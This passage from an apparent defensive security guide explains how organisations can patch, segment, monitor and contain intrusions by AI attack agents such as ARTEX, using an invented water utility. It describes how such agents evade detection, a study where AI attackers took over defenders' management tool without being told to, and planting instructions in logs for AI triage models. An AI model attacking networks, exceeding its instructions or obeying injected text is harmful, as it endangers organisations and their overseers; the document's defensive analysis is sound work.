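Some specialists doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects frequent three-day deadlines and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

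CISA says agencies can find the time by postponing other work. At one large agency it studied, only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. These figures are encouraging, but they come from one agency, and 1 per cent can still be a lot of work. If the agency had 100,000 open vulnerabilities, for example, 1,000 would be urgent.

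Most organisations take far longer than three days to fix a vulnerability. CISA officials cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. An attacker who gets a working exploit for one of these flaws in the first week therefore has many targets.

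The more serious objection is that an agency may meet the three-day deadline and still patch too late. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. If an AI agent turns that comparison into a working attack within a day, an agency that patches on the third day leaves its machine open for two days. Forensic triage partly makes up for this because the agency looks for an intruder, but the directive doesn't require triage for every three-day deadline. Agencies also have no patch to install when attackers have a zero-day, as with MONAI Label.

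This is a good argument against relying on patches alone, but patching quickly is still worthwhile. The NCSC's evidence suggests that most attacks with these frameworks use weaknesses defenders already know about, so an organisation that cut its delay from 43 days to three would block many of them. In the hours or days before a patch is installed, its protection depends on having few machines exposed to the internet and giving each of them little access to the rest of the network.

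For a small utility, the practical course is to let office computers update automatically and spend staff time on the public machines and the pumps. One person can check the four public machines in the example against the KEV catalogue every morning.

### When a system has to stay online without a patch

CISA recommends compensating controls when no patch exists or when installing one would stop something essential, but it gives no examples. The right control depends on what the attacker needs to exploit the flaw.

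If the attacker needs to connect to the machine, staff can put it behind the VPN or accept connections only from known addresses. If the flaw is in one feature, they can turn that feature off. A public payment page has to accept connections from anyone, so the utility could put a filter in front of the website to reject requests that match the known attack. Filters are weaker than the other two controls because an agent that gets an error can change its request and try again.

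The utility should also assume that the control will eventually fail. The exposed machine should hold no passwords that work elsewhere and should be able to contact only the few systems it needs. Blocking its other outgoing connections makes it harder for an intruder to download tools or send data out. *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks* (2026), daily.dev's summary of a guide from Google's security company Mandiant, lists restricting outgoing traffic among the guide's main measures. CISA's alert mentions outgoing traffic only as something to monitor.

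Temporary controls tend to become permanent, so each one needs an owner and an expiry date. Somebody should also test each control by trying the connection or request it is meant to block. If the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches, the only lasting remedy is to replace the device. A separate CISA directive, BOD 26-02, covers unsupported devices at the edge of a network. Halo Security's *CISA BOD 26-02 and the Risk of Unsupported Edge Devices* recommends recording when support for each device ends, which would let the utility budget for a new gateway before the old one becomes a danger.

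### Phishing-resistant MFA

Attackers often log in with stolen passwords, which patching does not prevent. CSO Online reports that in the breaches Verizon studied for its 2025 report, attackers got in by abusing credentials in 22 per cent of cases and by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20 per cent.

Ordinary MFA adds a second proof, such as a code sent by text message. This stops simple password guessing, but not a fake login page. An employee types the password and code into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site before the code expires. A hardware key or passkey prevents this because its cryptographic answer is tied to the website's address. On a fake site, the key either finds no matching account or produces an answer that the real site will reject, so the attacker doesn't get a usable login. Mandiant's guide lists FIDO2, the technical standard behind most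 of these keys, as the preferred option.

The utility should start with its administrators and everyone who uses the gateway, then extend the requirement to other staff. Mandiant also gives priority to systems from which one person can control many other systems, according to TechInformed's *Google refreshes destructive attack guidance for cloud control planes*. At the utility, these would include the program that manages office laptops, which can erase any of them remotely. Mandiant's guide also recommends giving fewer people permission to erase devices, which CISA's alert doesn't mention.

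CISA pairs MFA with the removal of "legacy authentication methods" because a strong login protects little if a weak one still works. Older email programs, for instance, may send only a name and password and can't ask for a second proof, so an attacker with the password can log in that way. The same problem arises when the system offers a text message to anyone who claims to have lost a key, or when the help desk resets accounts for callers it can't identify. Attackers can also get around MFA by stealing a session. After a successful login, the browser keeps a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page, and malicious software on the computer can copy it.

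To check that multifactor authentication (MFA) is enforced, staff can search the login records for anyone who got in with only a password. They should also try to log in that way themselves, using a test account and an old email program. Software settings may show MFA as "enabled" even though some accounts are exempt, but exempt accounts will show up in the login records.

### Why MFA does not protect an application's key

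The utility's backup program runs unattended at night. It can't touch a hardware key or approve a message on a phone, so it identifies itself with a secret stored in a file. The servers check only whether that secret is correct, so anyone who copies the file can log in as the backup program, even if every employee has a hardware key.

CISA singles out service principals, such as the backup program's, in its advice on least privilege. It doesn't explain why in the alert, but the ConnectWise attack is reason enough, because the credentials stolen there belonged to an application. Attackers had used a similar approach against Drift, a chat product from Salesloft. According to threat researcher Austin Larsen, they took Drift's access tokens and used them to get into hundreds of customers' Salesforce systems, which hold sales and customer records. Even if an employee used MFA when first connecting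 Drift to Salesforce, the token represented permission already given, so Salesforce didn't need to require MFA again.

Agents make this kind of theft faster. Google reported in September that AI agents had stolen thousands of credentials within hours (Lojo, 2026, *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*).

Programs need their own protections. The utility can keep the backup key in a vault, a system that releases secrets only to approved programs, and change the key regularly. Better still, it can replace the permanent key with credentials that expire after an hour or so. It can also set the servers to refuse the key unless the connection comes from the backup server, which makes a copy useless to an intruder on any other machine. These steps make the key harder to steal or use, but its permissions determine how much damage an intruder can do with it.

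### Least privilege for programs and appliances

Under least privilege, a backup program could read the files it copies and do nothing else. In practice, programs often have far more access. An installer may ask for administrator rights because this avoids support calls, and nobody removes those rights later.

A sensible first step is to list the accounts and programs that can reach the most machines, then compare what each is allowed to do with what it has done over the past few months. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* recommends regular audits of this kind for user and service accounts, and Google offers a tool that helps find excess permissions in its cloud. Mandiant's guide is more specific than CISA's about the tokens programs use to call one another, and advises limiting what each token can do.

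Removing unused permissions is hard because they sometimes turn out to be necessary. A program that prepares the annual accounts may need access to billing records for one week a year. If staff remove that access in June, they will discover the problem the following January, and whoever fixes it under pressure may restore administrator rights. It is safer to remove permissions in small batches and record each change, so that staff can restore only the missing one. They can test the result by logging in as the program and trying something it shouldn't be able to do, such as opening the payroll server.

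CISA applies the same principle to "public-facing appliances". An appliance is a device sold with its software already installed, such as a firewall or the utility's login gateway. The gateway must be reachable from the internet and connect to the internal network, and it may also hold credentials for checking employees' passwords. An attacker who controls it can therefore enter the internal network and may be able to use those credentials to go further. In 2023 Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, warned that attackers too often used network devices to gain unrestricted access, "leading to full-scale compromise", according to CISA.

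Owners also find it hard to see inside an appliance. Mandiant's *Establishing Resilience Against Edge Device Attacks* explains that these devices generally can't run endpoint protection, and that manufacturers usually don't let customers look at the underlying files. An intruder can therefore stay for a long time. In one series of espionage intrusions that concentrated on edge and remote-access systems, Mandiant found an average stay of 393 days, often longer than the victims had kept their logs. Those intrusions were quieter than ARTEX's attacks, but an agent can get in through the same gateway in minutes, and its operator can then stay quiet.

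The gateway at the utility should be able to check a login and pass the employee on to a short list of internal systems. It doesn't need an administrator's password or the key to the backup program. If it has to save its settings every night, it can have a separate credential that only allows writing to one folder.

### Segmentation

Least privilege restricts what an account may do, while segmentation restricts which machines can communicate. Segmentation divides a network into parts separated by firewalls or similar controls, which block every connection that staff haven't specifically allowed. Without it, a compromised laptop can try to connect to every other machine on the network, and if one has an unpatched flaw, the attacker may not need a password.

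The utility should begin with the machines that run the pumps and water treatment. Office staff need readings from these machines but rarely need to control them, so network controls could let data out and allow almost nothing in. Public-facing machines should have their own part of the network. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Mandiant recommends a similar separation in Google's cloud, where organisations would keep their public services in a dedicated project.

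CISA asks for "physical or logical boundaries" without saying which connections to block. Mandiant's guide is more specific about Windows networks, where intruders usually spread through functions that administrators use every day. It covers limits on file sharing (SMB), remote desktop (RDP), remote management (WMI) and NTLM, an old login method. One laptop seldom needs to open a remote desktop on another, so the utility can block that traffic between its office computers with little disruption. The block removes an easy way for an agent to move from machine to machine.

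Segmentation often weakens over time. Somebody opens a connection to fix an urgent problem and forgets to close it, or a manufacturer asks for remote access to a pump. A deeper problem arises when separate parts of the network share management software. Many organisations run dozens of virtual servers on one physical machine, and anyone who controls the software that manages these servers can control them all, whatever the firewall rules between them. Austin Larsen's *Hardening VMware vSphere Against BRICKSTORM* recommends blocking every path to this software from less trusted parts of the network, and letting administrators use it only from dedicated computers.

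A network diagram shows what its designers intended, which may differ from what the firewalls allow. Staff can check by connecting a test computer to the public part of the network and trying to reach every other machine. Any connection that succeeds but isn't on the approved list is a fault to fix. Staff should repeat the test after each significant change.

### How far one stolen key reaches

The utility's network shows how least privilege and segmentation work together. The numbers are illustrative. Of its 2,000 machines, 250 are servers, and the backup key can read all of them. An attacker has taken over the login gateway and found a copy of the key there.

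Staff could apply least privilege by replacing the single key with five, each of which reads 50 servers. They could also apply segmentation by allowing the gateway to connect only to the 25 servers that remote employees use.

| Protection | Machines the gateway can contact | Servers the stolen key can read | Servers the attacker can read from the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,999 | 250 | 250 |
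| Least privilege only | 1,999 | 50 | 50 |
| Segmentation only | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 50 | 5 |

To read a server, the attacker needs both a connection to it and a key that works there. If the 25 servers are split evenly among the five keys, each key opens five. Neither of the two measures is perfect, but together they cut the attacker's reach by 98 per cent.

The middle rows leave different risks, which the last column doesn't show. With least privilege alone, the attacker can read only 50 servers but can still contact all 1,999 other machines and look for unpatched flaws. With segmentation alone, the attacker can contact only 25 machines, but the key still works on 250 and becomes more dangerous if the attacker reaches a better-connected machine.

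If the servers also accept the key only from the backup server, an attacker on the gateway can't read any of them without first breaking into the backup server. The backup server needs the strongest protection because it stores copies of everything the keys can read.

The table covers only the attacker's first move. One of the five servers might hold an administrator's password in a forgotten file, which could let the attacker start again with much greater reach. The utility can check for this by giving an authorised tester control of the gateway and a copy of the key, then recording every machine the tester opens. The tester could use ARTEX for this.

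## Detecting an automated intrusion

Organisations need to detect intruders because patches, strong logins and segmentation all sometimes fail. CISA asks organisations to copy their logs to a separate system and to set alarms for the activity that automated intrusions tend to produce. Agents are usually easier to notice than a careful human intruder because they try so many things, but they may finish before anyone reads the alarm.

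### Copying logs to a separate system

A log is a machine's record of events such as logins, requests for web pages and programs starting. Most machines keep logs on their own disks, where an intruder with administrator rights can delete or edit them. To delete or edit entries already sent to a separate SIEM, the intruder would have to break into the SIEM too.

A central store also lets staff compare events on several machines. Suppose the water utility's gateway records a login at 02:10:04, the backup server records a use of its key at 02:10:31, and a billing server records someone reading its files at 02:10:50. Each event looks ordinary on its own, but together they show somebody crossing three machines in 46 seconds. Staff can only put the events in order if the machines' clocks agree, so every machine should take its time from the same source.

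The SIEM needs its own accounts as well as its own hardware. If the utility's administrators log in to it with their usual passwords, an attacker who steals one can erase both the original logs and the SIEM's copies. Monitoring software that can also control machines is more useful to an attacker than a SIEM that only receives logs. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on practice networks. In eight of ten runs on an office-style network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing machines, and used it to send commands, although nothing in their instructions suggested this.

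An intruder can also stop a machine from sending logs, so the SIEM should raise an alarm when a machine goes quiet. Some machines never send logs at all. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual account of the intrusions it investigates, advises organisations to forward logs from network devices and from the software that runs virtual servers, and to keep logs for well over 90 days so that they still show how a spy who has stayed a long time got in (Kutscher, 2026). Keeping logs that long matters less for an attack that lasts three hours, unless the agents leave a foothold that somebody uses months later.

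### Bursts, disabled tools and outgoing traffic

CISA's first warning sign is a high-volume burst of activity. A human intruder in a Windows network may go straight to one or two promising servers because checking them all takes too long. An agent can check everything with little extra effort. In the intrusions covered by its November Flash, the FBI saw agents list more than 110,000 entries in a network's directory of users and machines, send over 500 web requests to guess folder names, and test the permissions of stolen cloud credentials with checks that took less than a second. To detect such bursts, the utility needs logs from its web servers, its firewalls and the domain controllers that hold the directory.

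Staff also have to decide whether to count failed sign-ins per account or across the organisation. From 10 to 14 October, Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise attack, guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* reports that Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. Spread evenly over five days, that is about 157 failures an hour for each organisation but only about four for each account, which a forgetful employee could produce. A rule that counts failures across the organisation would probably catch this attack, which a per-account rule could miss.

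The second sign is a disabled security tool. Endpoint protection blocked some of ARTEX's attempts to spread, so an intruder with administrator rights has a good reason to turn it off. Few employees ever do, so this is rarer than a burst and more worrying. The tool can't report that it has stopped, so staff have to check the central console that manages it. They should also use that console to find machines that never had the tool, because ARTEX's agents look for those.

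CISA's third sign is outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine sending it. According to the alert, AOFs may connect to outside services while they exploit a flaw or copy data out. This is fairly easy to spot on servers because they usually connect to the same few services. The utility's billing server, for example, might contact only a bank and an update service. If it contacts a site that looks up the location of internet addresses, as ARTEX's agents did at some victims, staff should ask why. Firewall records and logs of domain-name lookups show these connections.

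The FBI asks ARTEX victims to report connections to AI companies and any unexplained AI bills, Todd writes. These signs appear only when the attacker runs an agent inside the victim's network or spends the victim's own AI credits. An attacker who runs ARTEX on a private server also contacts the model from there, so that traffic never passes through the victim's firewall.

### The FBI's technical signs

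On 5 December the FBI added more specific signs in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). Several involve application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data from one another. Only the signs in this table come from the FBI; the reasons and logs follow from how the frameworks work.

| Sign | Why an agent produces it | Logs that show it |
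|---|---|---|
| Queries to several APIs in rapid succession | It tests many interfaces at once to see which respond | Web server and API logs |
| Quick changes to failed requests | The model reads the error message and tries a corrected version | The same logs, including error codes and what each request asked for |
| Use of newly found credentials | One agent finds a password and another tries it at once | Sign-in logs for people and for applications |
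| Several accounts created within seconds | Software fills in the forms | Audit logs from the system that manages accounts |
| "artex" in user agents or file names | The operator has not changed a revealing name | Web server logs and endpoint protection records |

A user agent is a short piece of text that a browser or other program sends to a website to identify itself. The FBI gives "artex-auth-pentest" as an example.

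Quick changes to failed requests are probably the most distinctive of these signs. An ordinary scanning program works through a fixed list regardless of the server's responses. A programmer reads the error and corrects the request, but takes a minute or two. If a request fails because it lacks a date and a new one arrives three seconds later with a date in it, the sender is correcting errors as a programmer would, but as fast as a script. A single log entry doesn't show this, so staff need a rule that checks sequences of requests.

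*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of intruding agents run by small language models, supports watching sequences of commands. The study's agent often got stuck in loops and repeated similar commands, and these failures were easy to see in the records of the program that ran it. A defender sees only the activity that reaches the defender's own machines, and the study didn't test any defensive product.

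Staff can easily overlook new credentials if they check only people's sign-ins. All 151,000 password guesses failed, and the successful intrusion used the stolen ConnectWise credentials. Microsoft's sign-in service records application sign-ins separately from those of users, and Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told Todd that a team watching only users could miss the whole intrusion. Hogue-Spears suggests an alarm for any supplier's application that signs in from outside the supplier's usual infrastructure. At the utility, the equivalent alarm would sound whenever any machine except the backup server used the backup key.

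### Vetting the 102 addresses

The December announcement also lists IP addresses that the FBI connects with the attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number at 102. The FBI asks organisations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses. An attacker may rent a server for a week, and its address may then pass to a clinic or a payment company. If the utility blocked the payment company's address without checking, customers might be unable to pay their bills.

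Searching old logs for the addresses carries no such risk. If one of them tried to log in to the gateway in October, the utility has reason to investigate even if the address has since changed hands. Before blocking an address, staff can check what it has done recently and whether a supplier now uses it. They should also look at the traffic itself. The FBI found that the attackers sent password guesses through proxies, intermediate machines that hide the real source, so an address on the list may lead only to a proxy.

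An address list goes out of date quickly, since many ARTEX consoles stay online for only about a week. *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), a report on daily internet scans by the security foundation Shadowserver, shows that the number of exposed PentAGI copies fell from over 400 to below 200 within a week. Shadowserver shares its scan results free every day, which gives defenders a fresher list, but the list still needs vetting because it includes authorised testers.

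The user agent is even easier to change than an address, because the sender chooses it and can replace "artex" with the name of a common browser in one line of code. The FBI warns that attackers may change it after their first scans, sometimes to harmless-sounding words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". Staff who see such a label should check whether they have hired a tester for that day. A search for "artex" may well also miss renamed versions of the software, such as AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX. Shadowserver saw the number of exposed AntiFox copies grow from a handful to around 200 in a week. The search is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and a match has few innocent explanations, but finding no match does not rule out an intrusion.

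An agent's behaviour is harder to disguise than the name it gives. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that asked attacking agents for things like a short written explanation before giving them a password. About 90 per cent of the time, the researchers could tell from the agents' answers and writing style which of 15 language models was in use. When they told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model. The study used purpose-built decoys and a fixed list of models, so ordinary logs would reveal less.

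Behavioural signs will also go out of date. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect attacking agents, expect these agents' signatures to be short-lived because the models and the software around them keep changing. Defenders will have to revise their rules, though less often than they replace a list of addresses.

### False alarms at the water utility

A burst rule also reacts to innocent events such as software updates. Suppose the utility's rule checks each of its 2,000 machines every hour and misfires in 0.1 per cent of those checks. The rate sounds low, but the utility has a lot of machine-hours:

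2,000 machines × 24 hours × 0.001 = 48 false alarms a day

If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, 48 alarms a day make 12 hours of work for a handful of people who also have to run the network, and they will soon stop checking. Large organisations get even more alarms. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, which receives thousands of raw alerts a day. After software removes duplicates and obvious mistakes, a person still has to check hundreds of them.

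The utility can cut the number by requiring a second sign before it disturbs anyone, for example an outgoing connection that is new for that machine. Suppose this sign has a 1 per cent chance of appearing by coincidence in the same hour, whether or not there has been a burst:

48 × 0.01 = 0.48 false alarms a day, or about one every two days

Even with the paired rule, most alarms are false. If the utility has one real intrusion a year, the single rule produces 17,520 false alarms a year and the paired rule produces about 175, which staff can reasonably check.

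However, the paired rule misses more intrusions. If 90 per cent of intrusions cause a burst and 80 per cent of those also cause a new outgoing connection, the pair catches only 72 per cent. Detection may also be slower, because the second sign can come an hour after the first. The utility can still catch some of the missed intrusions by listing single-sign alarms for someone to skim each morning and interrupting people only for pairs.

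### When the two signs have the same cause

Multiplying by 0.01 is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that an innocent burst doesn't make the second sign more likely, but in a real network it often does. For example, a software update downloads files from a new address, contacts many machines and may briefly stop the endpoint protection, so one harmless event can set off every rule. If half of the innocent bursts come with a new outgoing connection, the utility gets 24 false alarms a day instead of one every two days.

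The alarms will also come in bursts. When every office computer installs the same update on one night, hundreds may trigger the rule at once, and a real intrusion that night would be hard to pick out.

Staff can write exceptions for known causes, but an intruder can use each exception to avoid detection. The backup program reads thousands of files every night and sends copies to outside storage, which looks much like data theft. If the utility exempts the program from the rules altogether, an attacker with the backup key is exempt too. A safer exception covers the program only when it runs from the backup server during its usual hours and sends data to its usual destination.

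### When the attacker slows down

An attacker can also avoid a burst rule by working slowly. Three experts consulted for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, thought detection by timing might catch unsophisticated automation but shouldn't be the main method. One pointed out that attackers learned long ago to randomise their timing, once defenders started looking for regular intervals. An agent with no deadline may not need to disguise its timing, because a large job divided into small steps can look like normal work.

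Slowing down to avoid detection gives the defender more time to respond. If the agents had read those 110,000 directory entries at 200 an hour to avoid triggering an alarm, they would have needed 550 hours, or about 23 days, during which the utility might have patched the gateway or changed the stolen password. But waiting is less of a drawback for an attacker using agents than for human intruders, since the same operator can attack other organisations in the meantime.

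A disabled security tool is suspicious however fast the attacker moves, and so is the backup key on the wrong machine. Decoys also work at any speed. The utility could leave a fake administrator password in a file on the gateway and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. No employee has a reason to try the password, so there should be almost no false alarms. Agents that use whatever credentials they find are especially likely to set off the alarm.

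Attacking agents can sometimes recognise decoys, however. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that correctly identified open-source decoy systems in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19 per cent without those instructions. A single false password among real files gives an agent fewer clues than a false server does, but a cautious agent might still not use it.

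Organisations' own AI agents will make slow attacks harder to find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to blend in with the authorised agents that companies use for IT administration, because both use the same tools and interfaces. A company that uses such agents should give each one its own identity, so that staff can at least tell from the logs which agent did what.

### Alarms that come too late

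The FBI uses the term "compressed detection window" for the short time that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders to respond. Suppose nobody at the utility reads alarms between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. With the single burst rule, 28 false alarms would be waiting in the morning and would take seven hours to check. An intruder who arrived at midnight and needed less than three hours would have finished long before anyone started reading.

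Measured detection times are much longer than that. Kutscher reports that in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between break-in and detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent. These figures are weak direct evidence about AOFs, because they predate ARTEX and include many intruders who worked hard to stay hidden. A noisy agent should be easier to detect, but defenders would have to cut detection times from days to minutes, and better alarms alone are unlikely to achieve that.

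Minor alarms also need faster attention than they used to. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and passing the access to another that does the damage. According to Kutscher, the median hand-over took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. It can be this fast because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. A routine malware alarm that staff could once leave for a few hours may now be the only warning before a ransomware attack.

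Replacing the night shift with software would help, but it is unclear how much. In experiments by Balassone and colleagues, AI defenders read the SIEM's alarms continuously, could block addresses and lock accounts, and had 30 minutes to prepare. The attackers still broke into at least two machines in all ten runs on the office-style network, and every run was decided within two to three hours. On a network modelled on military systems, the defenders won or held the attackers to a stalemate in all ten runs.

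The difference between the networks seems to have mattered more than the monitoring. In earlier tests without any defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over an office-style network and about 48 hours to take over a military one. Twenty runs are a small sample, and the researchers' company develops AI security products. Still, the results suggest that constant monitoring works best on a network that already slows intruders down.

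Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that each barrier makes an agent try again, and each attempt is another chance to notice it. Cairn spent hours guessing passwords unsuccessfully on one university server, which gave somebody plenty of time to see an alarm. If the first password had worked, there would have been almost nothing to see.

Teams can also have an AI model rank alarms by severity before people read them. But attackers write some of the text in the logs, including user agents and file names, and could hide instructions to the model there. The FBI gives a similar warning about AI tools that read emails and invoices, and advises organisations not to let such tools change system settings without a person's approval. A model that sorts alarms should therefore be able to rank them but not delete them or switch off rules.

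For the utility, the cheapest improvement is to send a few reliable alarms to the phone of whoever is on call. The single burst rule would set off the phone 28 times a night, and the employee would turn it off. The paired rule would set it off about two nights a week if its signs were independent, and an alarm on a decoy password would rarely ring by mistake. Answering the call still takes time, which is one reason the FBI wants the first steps of containment to run automatically.

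## Containing an intrusion before it spreads

CISA wants designated people to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" and teams to rehearse playbooks for four kinds of incident. The guidance doesn't list the actions or their order, so each organisation has to work out the steps for its own systems.

### Approval before the alarm

A preapproved action is a containment step that named people may take at once because the organisation authorised and tested it beforehand. CISA's advice to preapprove actions appears under the heading "Identify system owners", but the owner of a system is often not the person who disconnects it. At the water utility, the billing manager is responsible for the payment website and knows what an outage would cost, while the technician on call knows how to take the website offline. If the manager agrees beforehand to the conditions for taking it offline,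 the technician can act at 2 a.m. without first having to find the manager.

Eddy describes this part of the alert as "advance authorization". Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens finds the same advice in Countershift, the 90-day FBI campaign that Otto (2026) covers in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*. Eichenbaum told Zurier that organisations should "decide in advance who has the authority to act" and then give those people the means to do it. For example, a technician with written permission to disable an account also needs a login that can disable it.

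An approval such as "the technician may isolate servers" is too vague to rely on at night. A better one might let either of two named technicians disconnect any billing server after a decoy password triggers an alarm, provided they phone the billing manager within 30 minutes. It would also include steps for reconnecting the server. Naming two technicians is safer because one may be on holiday or sleep through the call.

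The utility also has to protect the power to isolate machines, because an intruder could misuse it. The AI attackers in Balassone and colleagues' experiments similarly misused the defenders' management tool. The technicians' containment role should therefore let them isolate machines and disable accounts but not run programs on the machines, and it should require phishing-resistant MFA.

### First steps for the four playbooks

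CISA names the four types of incident. The steps, approvers and interruptions in this table are a possible version for the invented utility.

| Incident | First steps, in order | Who approves them in advance | What they interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing exploitation, for example of the payment website | Cut the server's internal and outgoing connections; show customers a maintenance page from another machine; disable every credential the server held; look for programs the intruder added | Billing manager | Online payments |
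| Identity compromise, for example of an employee's account | Block new logins; end open sessions; reset the password and second login proof; remove anything the intruder created with the account | IT manager | One person's work, or much more if the account belongs to an administrator |
| API authorisation abuse | Suspend the application or function involved; cancel its tokens; reverse its changes; restore it with fewer permissions | The application's owner | Everything that relies on that connection |
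| Exposed secrets or credentials | Cancel the secret; remove any credentials the intruder added; issue a new secret; search the logs for use of the old one | Owner of the program that uses the secret | That program, until staff install the new secret |

Staff cut the payment website's internal connections first because an intruder who spreads can do more damage than one confined to a single server. They leave the server running to preserve the evidence in its memory. The FBI saw ARTEX users leave web shells, small programs that accept commands through a web page. A patch doesn't remove a web shell, so staff should rebuild the server from a clean copy before they reconnect it.

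The login gateway needs its own version of this playbook, because disconnecting it cuts off everyone working from home, including any technician trying to contain the intrusion. The utility therefore needs a backup, such as a separate connection that staff normally keep switched off, or someone who lives near the office and can go in.

The disruption from locking out an account by mistake depends on whose account it is. An ordinary employee loses a few hours of work, so the IT manager can let any technician lock the account. The decision is harder for an administrator's account, because locking it may stop programs that no one remembers are running under it.

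The FBI saw attackers steal the krbtgt key, which a Windows network uses to protect the tickets that prove who has logged in. With this key, an attacker can forge a ticket for any account, so disabling accounts one at a time achieves little. Staff have to reset the key twice, because Windows still accepts the previous version after one reset. Two resets in quick succession can interrupt logins and services across the organisation, so the utility might leave this decision to its IT manager.

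API authorisation abuse can mean two different problems. In the simpler one, the utility's own API fails to check what a caller may see. The FBI lists web APIs that required no login, and others that returned somebody else's record when the attacker changed an identifier in the request. Staff have to turn off the faulty function, because if they only cancelled one customer's token, the attacker could use another account or none.

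In the other problem, the API works correctly and an attacker uses an application's genuine permissions, as in the ConnectWise attack that Microsoft reported. The customer can disable the supplier's application in its own part of the cloud without waiting for the supplier. But disabling a backup service stops the backups, which is risky when the intruder may be about to encrypt the servers. The approval should set a deadline, perhaps that evening, for the owner to arrange another backup.

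Exposed secrets need a quick response because attackers now search for them automatically. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. OAuth is a standard that lets an application act in another service with permission, and anyone who has the application's secret can impersonate it. Agents then used the compromised applications for further work inside the victims' organisations.

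During routine maintenance, staff install a new secret before cancelling the old one so that the application keeps running. After a leak, they should usually cancel the old secret first and accept the outage. They also need to list every credential the application accepts. The FBI saw attackers add their own credentials to existing OAuth applications, and those credentials still work after staff cancel the leaked secret.

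### Racing a three-hour attack

Suppose an agent needs exactly three hours to gain privileged access at the utility, which is the upper limit of the quick ARTEX cases that Microsoft reported. Every other figure in this example is illustrative. An alarm sounds at minute 20 and waits in a queue for 45 minutes. The technician who reads it takes 40 minutes to reach a senior colleague and explain the problem. A manager needs 60 minutes to approve the isolation, and the technician needs 20 minutes to carry it out:

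20 + 45 + 40 + 60 + 20 = 185 minutes

The technician disconnects the machine five minutes after the attacker has gained control of an administrator's account.

| Stage | No preapproval | Preapproved technician | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Minute 20 | Minute 20 | Minute 20 |
| Wait in the queue | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | None |
| Escalation | 40 minutes | None | None |
| Approval | 60 minutes | None | None |
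| Action | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Containment | Minute 185 | Minute 85 | Minute 21 |

Preapproval removes both the escalation and the approval only if the person who reads the alarm is also allowed to act. Together, those two steps take 100 of the 165 minutes between the alarm and containment. If the manager had approved the isolation in advance but only the senior colleague could perform it, the 40-minute escalation would remain and containment would come at minute 125, before a three-hour attack finished but after a two-hour one had.

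Preapproval doesn't shorten the queue or the work. Practice can shorten the work, since a technician who has isolated a server several times may need five minutes instead of 20. The queue is a bigger problem at night. If nobody reads alarms until 8 a.m., a technician with preapproval finishes at 8:20 instead of 10:00, and both are far too late for an attack that began at midnight.

Privileged access is also a rather late deadline for containment. An attacker who controls the gateway can immediately copy whatever is on it, so containment at minute 21 would protect more than containment at minute 85, even though both come before the three-hour mark. Hand-overs between criminal groups can take seconds, which is too quick for any technician to intervene.

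### Automatic containment

On 5 December, the FBI recommended that organisations automate "core containment actions", such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems. Staff would then review what had happened and decide what else to do. CISA, by contrast, had asked for authorised users to take these actions.

An organisation can follow both agencies by having the owner of a system approve a rule in advance, much as the owner would approve a technician's action. Roy Katmor, co-founder of Orchid Security, supports this approach and told Zurier that the government should set practical standards for automated containment. He argues that companies can't expect to counter autonomous attacks just by hiring more people.

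Britain's NCSC had been more cautious in September. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker might ask whether an exploit works, while a defender might ask who will allow the billing system to go offline.

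According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argues that an attacking agent gets a clear sign of success, such as its malware connecting back to the attacker, while a defending agent often gets no such sign. An attacker usually loses little if an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they "can’t shout at an attacker over the phone".

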